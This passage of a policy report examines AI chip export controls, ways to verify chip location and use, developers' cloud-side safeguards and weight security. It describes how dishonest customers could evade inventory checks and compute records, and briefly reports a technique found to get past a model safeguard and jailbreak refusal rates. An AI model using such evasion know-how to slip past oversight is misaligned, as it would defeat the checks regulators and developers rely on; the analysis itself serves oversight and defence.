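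Nvidia stopped its own sales much sooner than the government restricted everyone's, but neither step recovered any chips. The timing of the listing suggests that public pressure mattered. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay ten days before the listing. The Commerce Department had not added any company to the list since October 2025. The scandal in the title concerned a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China.

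The rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) refers to a "significant risk" of the listed companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed diverted anything. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary BIS listed the same day, says the subsidiary has never diverted restricted chips.

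Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to Congress in a closed session on 1 December and in public two days later. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, after the closed session, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said that they were Nvidia's. Huang was clearer in public, where Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* quotes him as saying that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them, probably through "our customer's customer's customer". He maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any.

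Huang's testimony is significant because he had a commercial reason to play smuggling down, but he did not say how many chips were smuggled, and his testimony does not prove any particular case. If he is right about where diversion happens, that is also a problem for the new rule, which makes a supplier check its customer's customers. The supplier would miss smuggling one step further down the chain unless the company in between reported it.

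### How many chips go astray

CNAS's 2025 report on AI chip smuggling has the most useful published estimate, a median of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Its range is wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, but narrower than the one AI Frontiers cited. The $50 million of GPUs seized in the Texas operation would be about 1,700 H100s at $30,000 each, or about 1% of the median estimate. This comparison is rough because the seizure was not limited to chips smuggled in 2024, but it suggests that known cases are only a small part of the smuggling.

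On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for chip sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. Its policy had left an opening for such sales over the previous year. *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* cites one unnamed industry source's estimate that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips through that opening. This estimate is sometimes mentioned alongside the smaller one for smuggling, but the sales it covers were apparently open. If both figures are roughly right, Chinese companies may have obtained more computing power through gaps in the rules than through smuggling, which is a good reason to regulate renting.

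### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, which makes it awkward for the agency to claim later that it already had that power. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

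BIS argues that it is regulating the hardware. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is fairly persuasive for a new shipment, because the exporter is sending a physical item and export law has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with it. It is less persuasive for chips already in a data centre. When the operator in Japan accepts a second Chinese customer, the chips stay with the operator, and BIS has to call the change of customer a "transfer". A court could uphold the rule for new exports and reject it for installed chips, in which case the United States would have a say only when chips are delivered.

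BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies is harder to defend. BIS says companies that broke that rule should report themselves. The National Law Review openly ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed all along without anyone noticing. A company that relied on BIS's own advice about computing services would probably have a reasonable defence, and it has little incentive to report itself.

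### Enforcing the duties abroad

Much of the system depends on the honesty of the companies it regulates. The presumption of knowledge applies to a data centre that refuses to answer, but not to one that lies convincingly. A Chinese company could, for example, rent 1,000 H100s through a Singapore firm with a local director and forged ownership records. Even if the data centre checks the records in good faith and the chip supplier checks the data centre, both may conclude that no licence is necessary.

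The paperwork can still help an investigator. BIS learns from monthly reports which recipients claim American ownership, and an investigator can check those claims against company registers. A forged document may also be easier to prosecute than an unwritten arrangement. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could then check a company's statements against those disclosures. Such records make lying riskier for a company that intends to stay in business, but do little to deter a shell company that will soon disappear.

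A foreign operator may have no property or staff in the United States for an American court to reach, but it usually needs more American chips. An operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company at, say, $2 an hour each would earn about $17.5 million a year. If it plans to spend $300 million on Nvidia's next generation, it has little reason to risk its supply for that income. The threat of losing supply is weaker if the operator can buy Chinese chips instead. BIS can also put pressure on the host country. It says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, but using these against a large trading partner such as Singapore would be costly.

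BIS also has few people to check what companies tell it, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) rightly points out. The rule reduces the burden somewhat by making suppliers do the first checks, and David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the House in February that the government was stepping up its work against smuggling. But suppliers' red flags and monthly reports will also give BIS more leads to follow, and officials took at least 22 months to list Megaspeed after opening an investigation into it. If an AI chip works for about three years, a diverted chip could spend more than half of that time in China before the government acted.

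## What each side needs in order to verify the arrangement

Export law relies on what companies say about their customers, so a company that lies carefully can satisfy it. Verification means checking such statements against evidence that whoever made them does not control. The supplier wants to know whether the customer is keeping to the terms, and the customer wants to know whether the supplier has only the powers it declared. An outside party, such as a regulator or another state, wants to know whether it can believe either of them. It proves little that the supplier and customer give the same account, because a chipmaker and a neocloud that both profit from a sale may both prefer not to check closely.

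To verify the arrangement, each side has to let the other, or somebody the other trusts, inspect things it would rather keep private. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and promises to keep them in the country and to report any training run above an agreed size. The supplier promises that it can check where the chips are but cannot shut them down. Most of the evidence about the company's promises is in its data centre, while the evidence about the supplier's promise is in its design files, its factories and the safe where it keeps its signing keys.

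### Seven kinds of access

Here is what each party loses when it lacks a particular kind of access:

| Access | Supplier's loss | Customer's loss | Outside party's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chip inventory | Any way to notice that a chip has gone | Proof that it still has everything it bought | The total behind a claim that "all chips passed" |
| Network connections | Frequent checks, including timed replies | A chance to record what the chips send out | Readings that come straight from the chips |
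| Site visits | A check on chips that do not reply | Evidence of how the supplier builds chips and guards its keys | A view that neither side has arranged |
| Inspectable firmware | Little, because it wrote the firmware | Any view of the commands the firmware accepts | The same, so it must take the supplier's word |
| Records of computation | Evidence of how much work the chips have done | Evidence to clear itself if somebody accuses it | A way to compare reported work with actual work |
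| Tamper-evident seals | Confidence that the chips still report honestly | Confidence that nobody altered the chips in transit | Confidence that nothing has changed since the last visit |
| Control of signing keys | The ability to issue fixes and approve software | A veto over new firmware | Assurance that neither side can change the system after a check |

A supplier that only wants to know where its chips are doesn't need records of computation, but one that wants to enforce a limit on training needs nearly everything on the list. A gap in one item can make the others ineffective.

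*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, divides compliance into four questions. Did the customer describe its work accurately? Does that work obey the rules? Were the chips in known data centres used for anything else? Does the customer have data centres that nobody knows about? A customer that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. For example, if inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but only 20% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre.

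### Counting chips by sample

An inspector who has a complete list of chips does not need to see them all. She can pick serial numbers at random, ask the customer to produce those chips, and have each one sign a fresh challenge to show that it is genuine. If a share p of the listed chips is missing and she checks n of them, her chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% missing and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Smaller losses take many more checks to find:

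| Share of listed chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects these results, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000 chips, enough for a serious AI project, so a regulator may care more about the number missing than the percentage. The remote-access rule, for example, sets its threshold at about 758 H100s. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 758 chips are missing, an inspector needs about 390 checks in a fleet of 100,000 and about 3,950 in a fleet of a million.

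A chip may also be missing for innocent reasons, since AI chips in large clusters fail fairly often and some will be away for repair. If 0.5% of an honest customer's chips are absent on any given day, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector should then ask for the repair records before accusing anybody. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests gradually harsher responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty.

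The formula assumes that the inspector chooses each chip independently, which matters when a customer moves whole racks. Suppose the customer has 7,200 chips in 100 racks of 72 and sends one rack abroad, so that 1% of the chips are missing. If the inspector draws 300 serial numbers at random from the whole list, she has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If she saves time by choosing four racks at random and checking all 288 chips in them, her chance falls to 4%, because the missing chips all belong to one rack and she has checked only four of the 100.

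The inspector could instead check one chip in every rack. This takes only 100 checks and is certain to expose a missing rack, but if the customer has taken one chip from each of 72 racks, it has only about a 63% chance of finding a gap. If she always uses the same plan, the customer can remove chips in the way that plan is least likely to detect, so she should mix the two plans and keep her choice to herself until she arrives. She should also give little notice, because a customer that hears on Monday about a Thursday visit can bring back a rack it has lent to someone across the border.

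An incomplete inventory weakens an inspection more than a small sample does. If a distributor diverts 100 of 10,000 chips before anyone lists them, the inspector draws from a list of 9,900 chips that are all present, so she cannot find a missing one however many she checks. If the list includes half of the diverted chips, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of them, but checking the list cannot reveal the other half.

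A register of chips has to start with the manufacturer instead of the customer. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023, which would make a register practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using video cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips already in use are a problem, because someone would have to trace where they went. Inspectors could also search for unlisted data centres, but the working paper treats such searches only as a supplement. A well-hidden site may not show up in satellite images, and developers are learning to spread training over many smaller sites.

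### Records of computing that keep the work secret

A chip count shows that the customer still has its chips but says nothing about what they do. Records of computation could fill this gap without exposing the customer's data or models. A system that combines the main proposals would work roughly like this:

1. A meter in each chip counts arithmetic operations. It can only go up, and it keeps its value when the power goes off.
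2. At regular intervals, the chip signs the total with its secret key.
3. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights. It computes a short string from each snapshot and from the data used since the last one, and gives the verifier only the strings. Nobody can work back from a string to the weights, but, as with the measurements in attestation, any later change would show.
4. The verifier adds up the signed totals and compares them with the work the developer has declared.
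5. The verifier picks some stretches between snapshots at random. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have helped to secure, repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results match.

For example, suppose 1,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days. Their signed totals add up to about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer says it trained a model with 20 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, that takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. This leaves about 3.2 × 10²³ operations unexplained, enough to train a second model with 10 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens.

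The explanation may be innocent, since developers abandon runs, test models and answer customers' questions, and training software sometimes repeats a calculation to save memory. The developer would have to declare this work too, and the verifier could sample it in the same way. If the developer had invented 5% of the stretches it declared, the verifier could repeat 59 of them and have a 95% chance of catching at least one invented stretch. If there were 1,000 stretches in total, this would take about 6% of the original computation.

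The trusted cluster keeps the work secret by dividing control of the building. The verifier supplies and runs the computers in an inner room. The customer controls the space around it, blocks radio signals and unapproved cables, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The cluster can take in the weights but outputs only a short answer. If the cluster does the arithmetic and reports that the totals agree, the verifier does not need to learn even the size of the model.

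Little of this is ready for use against a dishonest customer. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the counters on today's chips. They also warn about selective reporting, in which a developer provides honest records from 800 chips but omits another 200 that worked on the same model. To catch this, the verifier needs the chip inventory and evidence of which chips were connected. Repeating parts of the training is not foolproof either, because a developer may be able to construct plausible snapshots for a run that never happened. Shavit, who proposed using this check for regulation in 2023, left a provably secure and efficient version to future work.

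Some of the technology needed for verification already exists. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developers have published a limited tool that issues signed certificates linking a model to its code and data. The UK AI Security Institute has also piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot shows that the technology can protect both sides' secrets when they cooperate, but not that it can detect cheating, because everyone involved wanted the pilot to succeed.

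A verifier that distrusts the chips' own meters could attach separate devices. Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Engineers would have to redesign some of the connecting hardware for the taps to copy all of it, and the taps would be useless on encrypted traffic unless the customer shared the key. Power meters are easier to add to existing servers, but the power used by a small secret job could fall within their margin of error. A verifier can also use software to guess the type of work from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in recognising AI training across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested this against customers who disguise their work.

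### Why the customer has the harder proof

A supplier can prove that a declared power works by using it. For example, if it says it can stop a chip, it can stop one while the customer watches. This shows that the power exists, but not that it would still work if the customer tampered with the chip.

A customer who watches a chip run learns almost nothing about whether the supplier can stop it, because a hidden command would have no effect until somebody sent it. If the command were a single 128-bit number, a customer who tried a billion numbers a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it. For the same reason, Nvidia's denial could not settle the Chinese regulator's questions about the H20.

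The customer has to study the design and then confirm that its own chips match it. The software that reports on a chip cannot fully verify itself, because malicious firmware could report the measurements of legitimate firmware. The customer therefore also needs to trust the hardware that the firmware runs on.

For hardware, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests randomly sampling chips, taking them apart layer by layer, and comparing their circuits with the published design. It lists the comparison as an unsolved research problem. O'Gara and colleagues add that hidden circuits become harder to find as chips become more complex.

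The sampling formula also applies here, but each check destroys a chip. If the maker had altered 1% of a shipment, the customer would need to take apart 299 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, that would cost about $9 million, excluding the laboratory's fees. If every chip had the same hidden circuit, taking apart one chip might be enough, provided the laboratory recognised the circuit.

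Even a perfect examination covers only the firmware installed at the time. The supplier could add a new means of control in the next update, so the customer would have to refuse the update or repeat the examination.

### Published code, laboratories and shared keys

O'Gara and colleagues, like Petrie and colleagues, favour open-source control mechanisms. They accept that chipmakers will worry about giving away trade secrets, so they would publish only the part that does the controlling. The customer then has to check that nothing in the unpublished part can bypass it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that a chip could contain an openly published root-of-trust design as a decoy while another circuit made the decisions.

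A reproducible build lets the customer check that the file a chip loads came from the published code. Source code is text for people to read, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the chip. If the supplier specifies every detail of this process, anyone who compiles the same source should get the same file. The customer can then compile the code separately, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for sealed weights, and compare the result with the supplier's file and with the measurement the chip reports. If they differ, the supplier needs to explain why. A match rules out a secret change between the source and the file, as long as the compiler has not been tampered with. It can't reveal a command that reviewers missed in the source, or a circuit in the chip that ignores the firmware.

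An independent laboratory can examine designs that the supplier refuses to publish. The customer should choose the chips for testing from its own delivery, because a supplier could send the laboratory a clean sample. The customer also has to trust the laboratory, which may depend on chipmakers for most of its business. To reduce this problem, each side could appoint its own laboratory. Publishing a design also helps laboratories test it. One expert interviewed for the RAND working paper described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are much easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix the flaws it finds.

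Jointly held keys could stop either side from changing the control mechanism alone after delivery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the mechanism unless several international parties had approved it. If an update needed signatures from both the supplier and a body the customer trusts, the supplier could not secretly add an off-switch, and the customer could not remove the location check. But security fixes would also need both signatures, so during a trade dispute either side could leave a known flaw unpatched by refusing to sign. Shared keys also would not protect against a capability built into the hardware before the chip left the factory.

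A customer that combines all four remedies can make a hidden power much harder to build and keep secret, but it still has no proof that the power is absent. That is probably good enough for a bank, but a military that expects to fight the supplier's government may reasonably decide it is not enough.

### What an outside party can check for itself

A regulator that wants to form its own view instead of trusting the supplier's result needs to choose which chips to test, send its own challenges and keep the results. It also needs the customer's permission to enter the site, and the customer will suspect the regulator's inspectors or equipment of spying.

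In arms control, representatives of the host country accompany nuclear inspectors everywhere, and something similar could work in a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that all parties use monitoring devices with the same simple, published design. The customer could scan every device, take a random sample apart, and physically limit how much data the rest can send. These checks are more practical for a monitoring device than for an AI chip, because a device that only measures power can be very simple.

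Either a rival state or an international body could do the checking. Customers may trust an international body more, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a large state. The working paper mentions a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

It also proposes six layers of verification, so that one can fail without ruining the whole system. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three depend on people: programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers need the least preparation. A large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. But a government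 could use a small, carefully watched team, and as AI takes over more engineering work, there will be fewer people who might talk.

Employees could also help the customer. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience said that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Some employees would therefore know if a supplier added a secret off-switch.

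The six layers are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A single eight-GPU server holding a sealed model is far below that scale, and its misuse would be hard to detect with most of these methods.

### How ready the methods are

In one of the two broad surveys of hardware controls, Ansari reviewed proposals published from 2022 to 2026, grouped them into 20 mechanisms and rated how ready each one is for use. He adapted his four ratings from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade a technology from a basic idea (1) to a system in use (9). "Currently deployable" corresponds to levels 7 to 9, "near-term" to 4 to 6, "requires R&D" to 2 and 3, and "speculative" to 1. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He did not consult a panel of experts, and he says that secret work by companies or governments may be further along.

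O'Gara and colleagues give no ratings. Their 2025 paper came out of a workshop in August 2024 with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and it mostly lists what nobody yet knows. Their remarks can still be compared with Ansari's ratings:

| Method | Ansari | O'Gara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Currently deployable | Some help against tampering, but inspectors can only be so thorough |
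| Register of chips | Near-term | Would store each chip's public key; no view on readiness |
| Location from timed replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance | Regional accuracy and false alarms are open questions |
| Meters that count operations | Requires R&D | Counters exist, but not ones that users cannot reset |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D | Proofs that cover many GPUs are an open question |
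| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative inside chips; near-term outside them | Later chips may include the encryption hardware this needs |
| Joint approval | Speculative for training runs | Suggested for updates and licences; no view on readiness |

O'Gara et al. and Ansari differ most on connections between chips. O'Gara et al. treat checking and limiting these connections as one of their four main mechanisms, while Ansari doubts that limits inside chips will be useful for long. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a verifier can use information about connections to check a developer's records even if limiting them would no longer prevent anything.

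Site visits, which Ansari rates highly, are ready for finding missing chips but much less ready for finding hidden circuits. An inspector can already walk into a data centre and read serial numbers. But Ansari also cites a study of AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level of assurance includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware. They call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

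Asad and Grunseid tested confidential computing on eight B200s, so one of his reasons for rating it as unready, that it does not yet work across several GPUs, is out of date. His rating may still be right, because a large training run uses thousands of chips.

Research on international agreements gives no more reason for optimism about the technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research before they can be used. It still considers many agreements verifiable, even at short notice, given enough political will and some participation by the countries being monitored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also expects the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, and relies on the human layers in the meantime. A supplier signing a contract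 this year is therefore limited to chip lists, site visits, seals, location checks on cooperative customers, and information the customer's staff are willing to give.

### An air-gapped government site

Several items on this list may be unavailable at a classified site. Suppose a foreign defence ministry keeps 2,000 American chips and a sealed model on an air-gapped network. The supplier knows the chips' serial numbers, but the ministry may refuse to say which building the chips are in.

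A landmark can't time a chip's reply if the chip has no network connection. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict between location checks and air gaps as an open question. A ministry official could carry out a disk of signed statements that would show that the chips still existed and which firmware they had loaded, but not where they were.

The ministry might admit an inspector with a security clearance and let her see a new random sample of 30 chips each year. If 1% of the chips were missing, she would have a 26% chance of discovering it on her first visit and about a 60% chance within three annual visits, but by then the chips would be near the end of their working life. Seals would help her notice tampering with the chips she saw, but the ministry would decide which rooms she could enter.

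Records of computation could suit the site because a trusted cluster needs no outside connection. The cluster could sit in the building and give a single answer, such as whether the chips had stayed below an agreed amount of training. The ministry might accept releasing a yes or no, but it would probably object to releasing the total, which would tell a foreign company how much secret work the ministry was doing. However, the technology is not ready, and only the ministry could notice if the supplier's equipment did something else.

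The ministry is in a much stronger position than an ordinary customer. No remote command can reach its chips, so the supplier could not use most hidden controls. The ministry must still guard against controls that need no outside message, such as an undeclared expiry date or a trigger concealed in an update. Its specialists can compile and test each update before anyone carries it into the building, and they can take some chips apart.

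The supplier would depend mainly on the contract, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Another state would probably not get into the building, so it would have to rely on its intelligence services or on an employee willing to risk prison by revealing what the ministry was doing.

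## Comparison with cloud access and with protection against theft

A supplier that keeps the chips and weights in its own data centre does not need a ministry official to grant it access. It can see which software is running, replace that software, and stop serving a customer. The customer has only an account to tamper with. AI developers used all of these powers in 2026, and their announcements show fairly clearly what customers lose as a result.

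### What a supplier can do in its own cloud

Once a supplier knows who its customers are, it can give some of them more access than others. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI trained a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for their work. If it had delivered readable weights instead, any member could have passed the model on to people OpenAI had not verified.

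OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) confirmed that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later to defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The model refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Monitoring software can also interrupt a task. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before continuing, while a task started by a customer's own program stops.

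These outer layers are necessary because trained refusals do not always work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In the cloud, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) and investigators may catch some of the remaining 8.5%. Somebody running a readable copy of the model would have no reason to keep the classifiers, and the investigators would not contact them.

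A cloud supplier can also change a safeguard for all users at once. After Amazon researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

A supplier can withdraw service within hours. The June order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the company announced the same day that it was removing access. Most customers had no notice and went without Fable 5 for 19 days, though they could still use Anthropic's other models.

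OpenAI gave the coding company Cursor much longer notice. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. These 76 days were the longest notice the contract provided for, but OpenAI would not supply any future models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said that companies run by Elon Musk had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing developer, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens OpenAI's own coding product. Whichever motive mattered more, Cursor loses the models even though, as far as OpenAI's notice shows, it had not broken the contract.

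### False identities and resale

A supplier can check a customer's passport or company registration when the customer opens an account, but this does not show who uses the account later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 so its systems could compare activity over time.

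Automated monitoring also produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so less than 1% of its flags will be correct. A supplier that cut off every flagged customer would lose many honest ones. To avoid this, the supplier needs more context or a person to review the flags, and both usually mean reading something the customer would prefer to keep private.

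Resale is harder to deal with because a reseller may be the only customer the supplier can see. If 5,000 people share one reseller's account, the supplier can only cut off all of them or none unless the reseller identifies them. The supplier also needs the reseller to be honest and pass on its decisions. During the June suspension, the software company Vercel stopped access through its own service and told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return.

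Withdrawing service from a reseller does not necessarily cut off all of its customers. IDC notes that developers can keep using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they have their own OpenAI accounts. This is a reasonable result for OpenAI because it can then deal with those developers directly.

### Monitoring without reading everything

Banks and hospitals often cannot let an outside company store their customers' records for 30 days. To address this, Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The activity data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees do not have to read anything.

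Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, welcomed the arrangement in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The arrangement works well when a thief has stolen an honest bank's credentials, because the bank wants to find the thief. If the customer itself is misusing the model, it works much less well, since the people who receive the warning may work for the person responsible. A supplier that offered this version to every customer would lose much of the control that cloud access gives it.

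Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible organisations use its Fable models without data retention, but only for internal business applications, presumably because a reseller's customers are hard to monitor.

OpenAI is testing a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, but OpenAI does not keep the customer's data. Because the warning goes to the supplier, a dishonest customer cannot just ignore it. But a narrow warning may not contain enough information for OpenAI to tell a false alarm from real misuse.

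### American-run data centres in the Emirates

A supplier can also put machines in the customer's country and keep operating them. The best-documented recent example is Microsoft's business in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser.

Microsoft operates the data centres. It says it has permission to send chips equivalent to 81,900 Nvidia A100s to the UAE, including 60,400 under licences from September 2025. A binding agreement between Microsoft and G42, drawn up with advice from the American and UAE governments, requires the companies to meet or exceed American standards for physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and identifying customers. Microsoft does not say who employs the guards.

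The entry rules are clearer. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) describes the terms of an earlier export licence, from September 2024, but it relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the licence's text. Microsoft had to keep out staff from countries under US arms embargoes and anyone on the Entity List. The restrictions also covered people working for any organisation headquartered in China, and people from embargoed countries could not use the chips to train models. The licence therefore controlled both entry to the building and remote use of the chips.

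G42 also wants to own chips. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from a Washington think tank, reports that G42 would like 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement, and that Emirati officials are frustrated with how the United States applies its controls. Middle East Eye describes a plan under which projects managed by American firms would receive 400,000 chips and G42 would receive 100,000 directly. The two arrangements divide responsibility differently:

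| | Microsoft's data centres | G42's own data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Microsoft | G42 |
| Physical security | Both companies must meet American standards | G42 describes its sites as physically locked down |
| Entry | No staff from embargoed countries or Chinese organisations, under the 2024 licence | G42 screens staff, customers and visitors, and employs no Chinese nationals there |
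| Who can see use | Microsoft | G42, with some visibility for American partners under a pilot scheme |

The account of G42's sites comes from Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The article also reports that G42 can detect changes in computing activity that might mean a customer is training a very large model. G42 was negotiating for export licences at the time, so it had a strong incentive to describe its security favourably.

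For the pilot scheme, G42 is building a system it calls Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises that American partners will see in real time who is using American chips, through cryptographic tracking of every workload. If the system works as described, it would identify the chips' users, which a location check does not do. But the source is a government's advertisement for an unfinished system, and an American official quoted on the same page calls the scheme voluntary, so G42 could presumably end it.

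The Commerce Department made approval of chips for G42 depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department in January to publish them, so the conditions that a rival chip buyer or an outside verifier would most like to study were still secret then.

American policy has since moved towards ownership by approved buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), in force since 10 July 2026, lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. Government-owned companies do not automatically get the same right. The rule also approves certain American AI companies and two based in the UAE, but the UAE-based companies must become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Approval does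 not remove restrictions on how recipients use the chips, so an approved company would apparently still need permission for rentals covered by the later remote-access rule.

The new campus in Abu Dhabi combines the two arrangements. G42 is the developer of the campus's first large cluster, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are its joint operators, according to Fast Company Middle East. The American companies can therefore control accounts, software and daily operations, while the land, power supply and police remain Emirati.

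This arrangement gives the supplier nearly as much control over an ordinary customer as it has in its own cloud at home, but less control against the host state. If the UAE took over Microsoft's buildings, Microsoft could close accounts and withhold its software, but it could not remove the chips. If Microsoft's "A100 equivalents" are based on TPP, the licensed chips would match about 26,000 H100s, worth nearly $800 million at $30,000 each. Microsoft also uses its UAE chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so anyone who seized running machines might get readable weights as well, unless the operators shut the machines down first or confidential computing withstood the attack.

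### Protecting weights from thieves

Cloud access protects a model only while nobody steals the weights from the supplier. Weight security covers measures against such theft, whether by outside hackers or by employees. The supplier can keep fewer copies of the weights, encrypt them, and give fewer employees access. It can also require two people to approve any access and monitor for unusual transfers.

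The developer can also limit how fast data leave the building. In the Blackwell tests described earlier, an eight-chip server produced about 5,700 tokens a second, which is roughly 23 kilobytes of text. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 500 days to leave. Limiting each server to ten times that rate would leave ample capacity for customers' answers, and a thief would still need 50 days to send out the file. However, if the thief could send different parts of the file through 100 servers, the transfer would take half a day, so the developer needs to limit the building's total output too.

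RAND proposed five security levels in 2024, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
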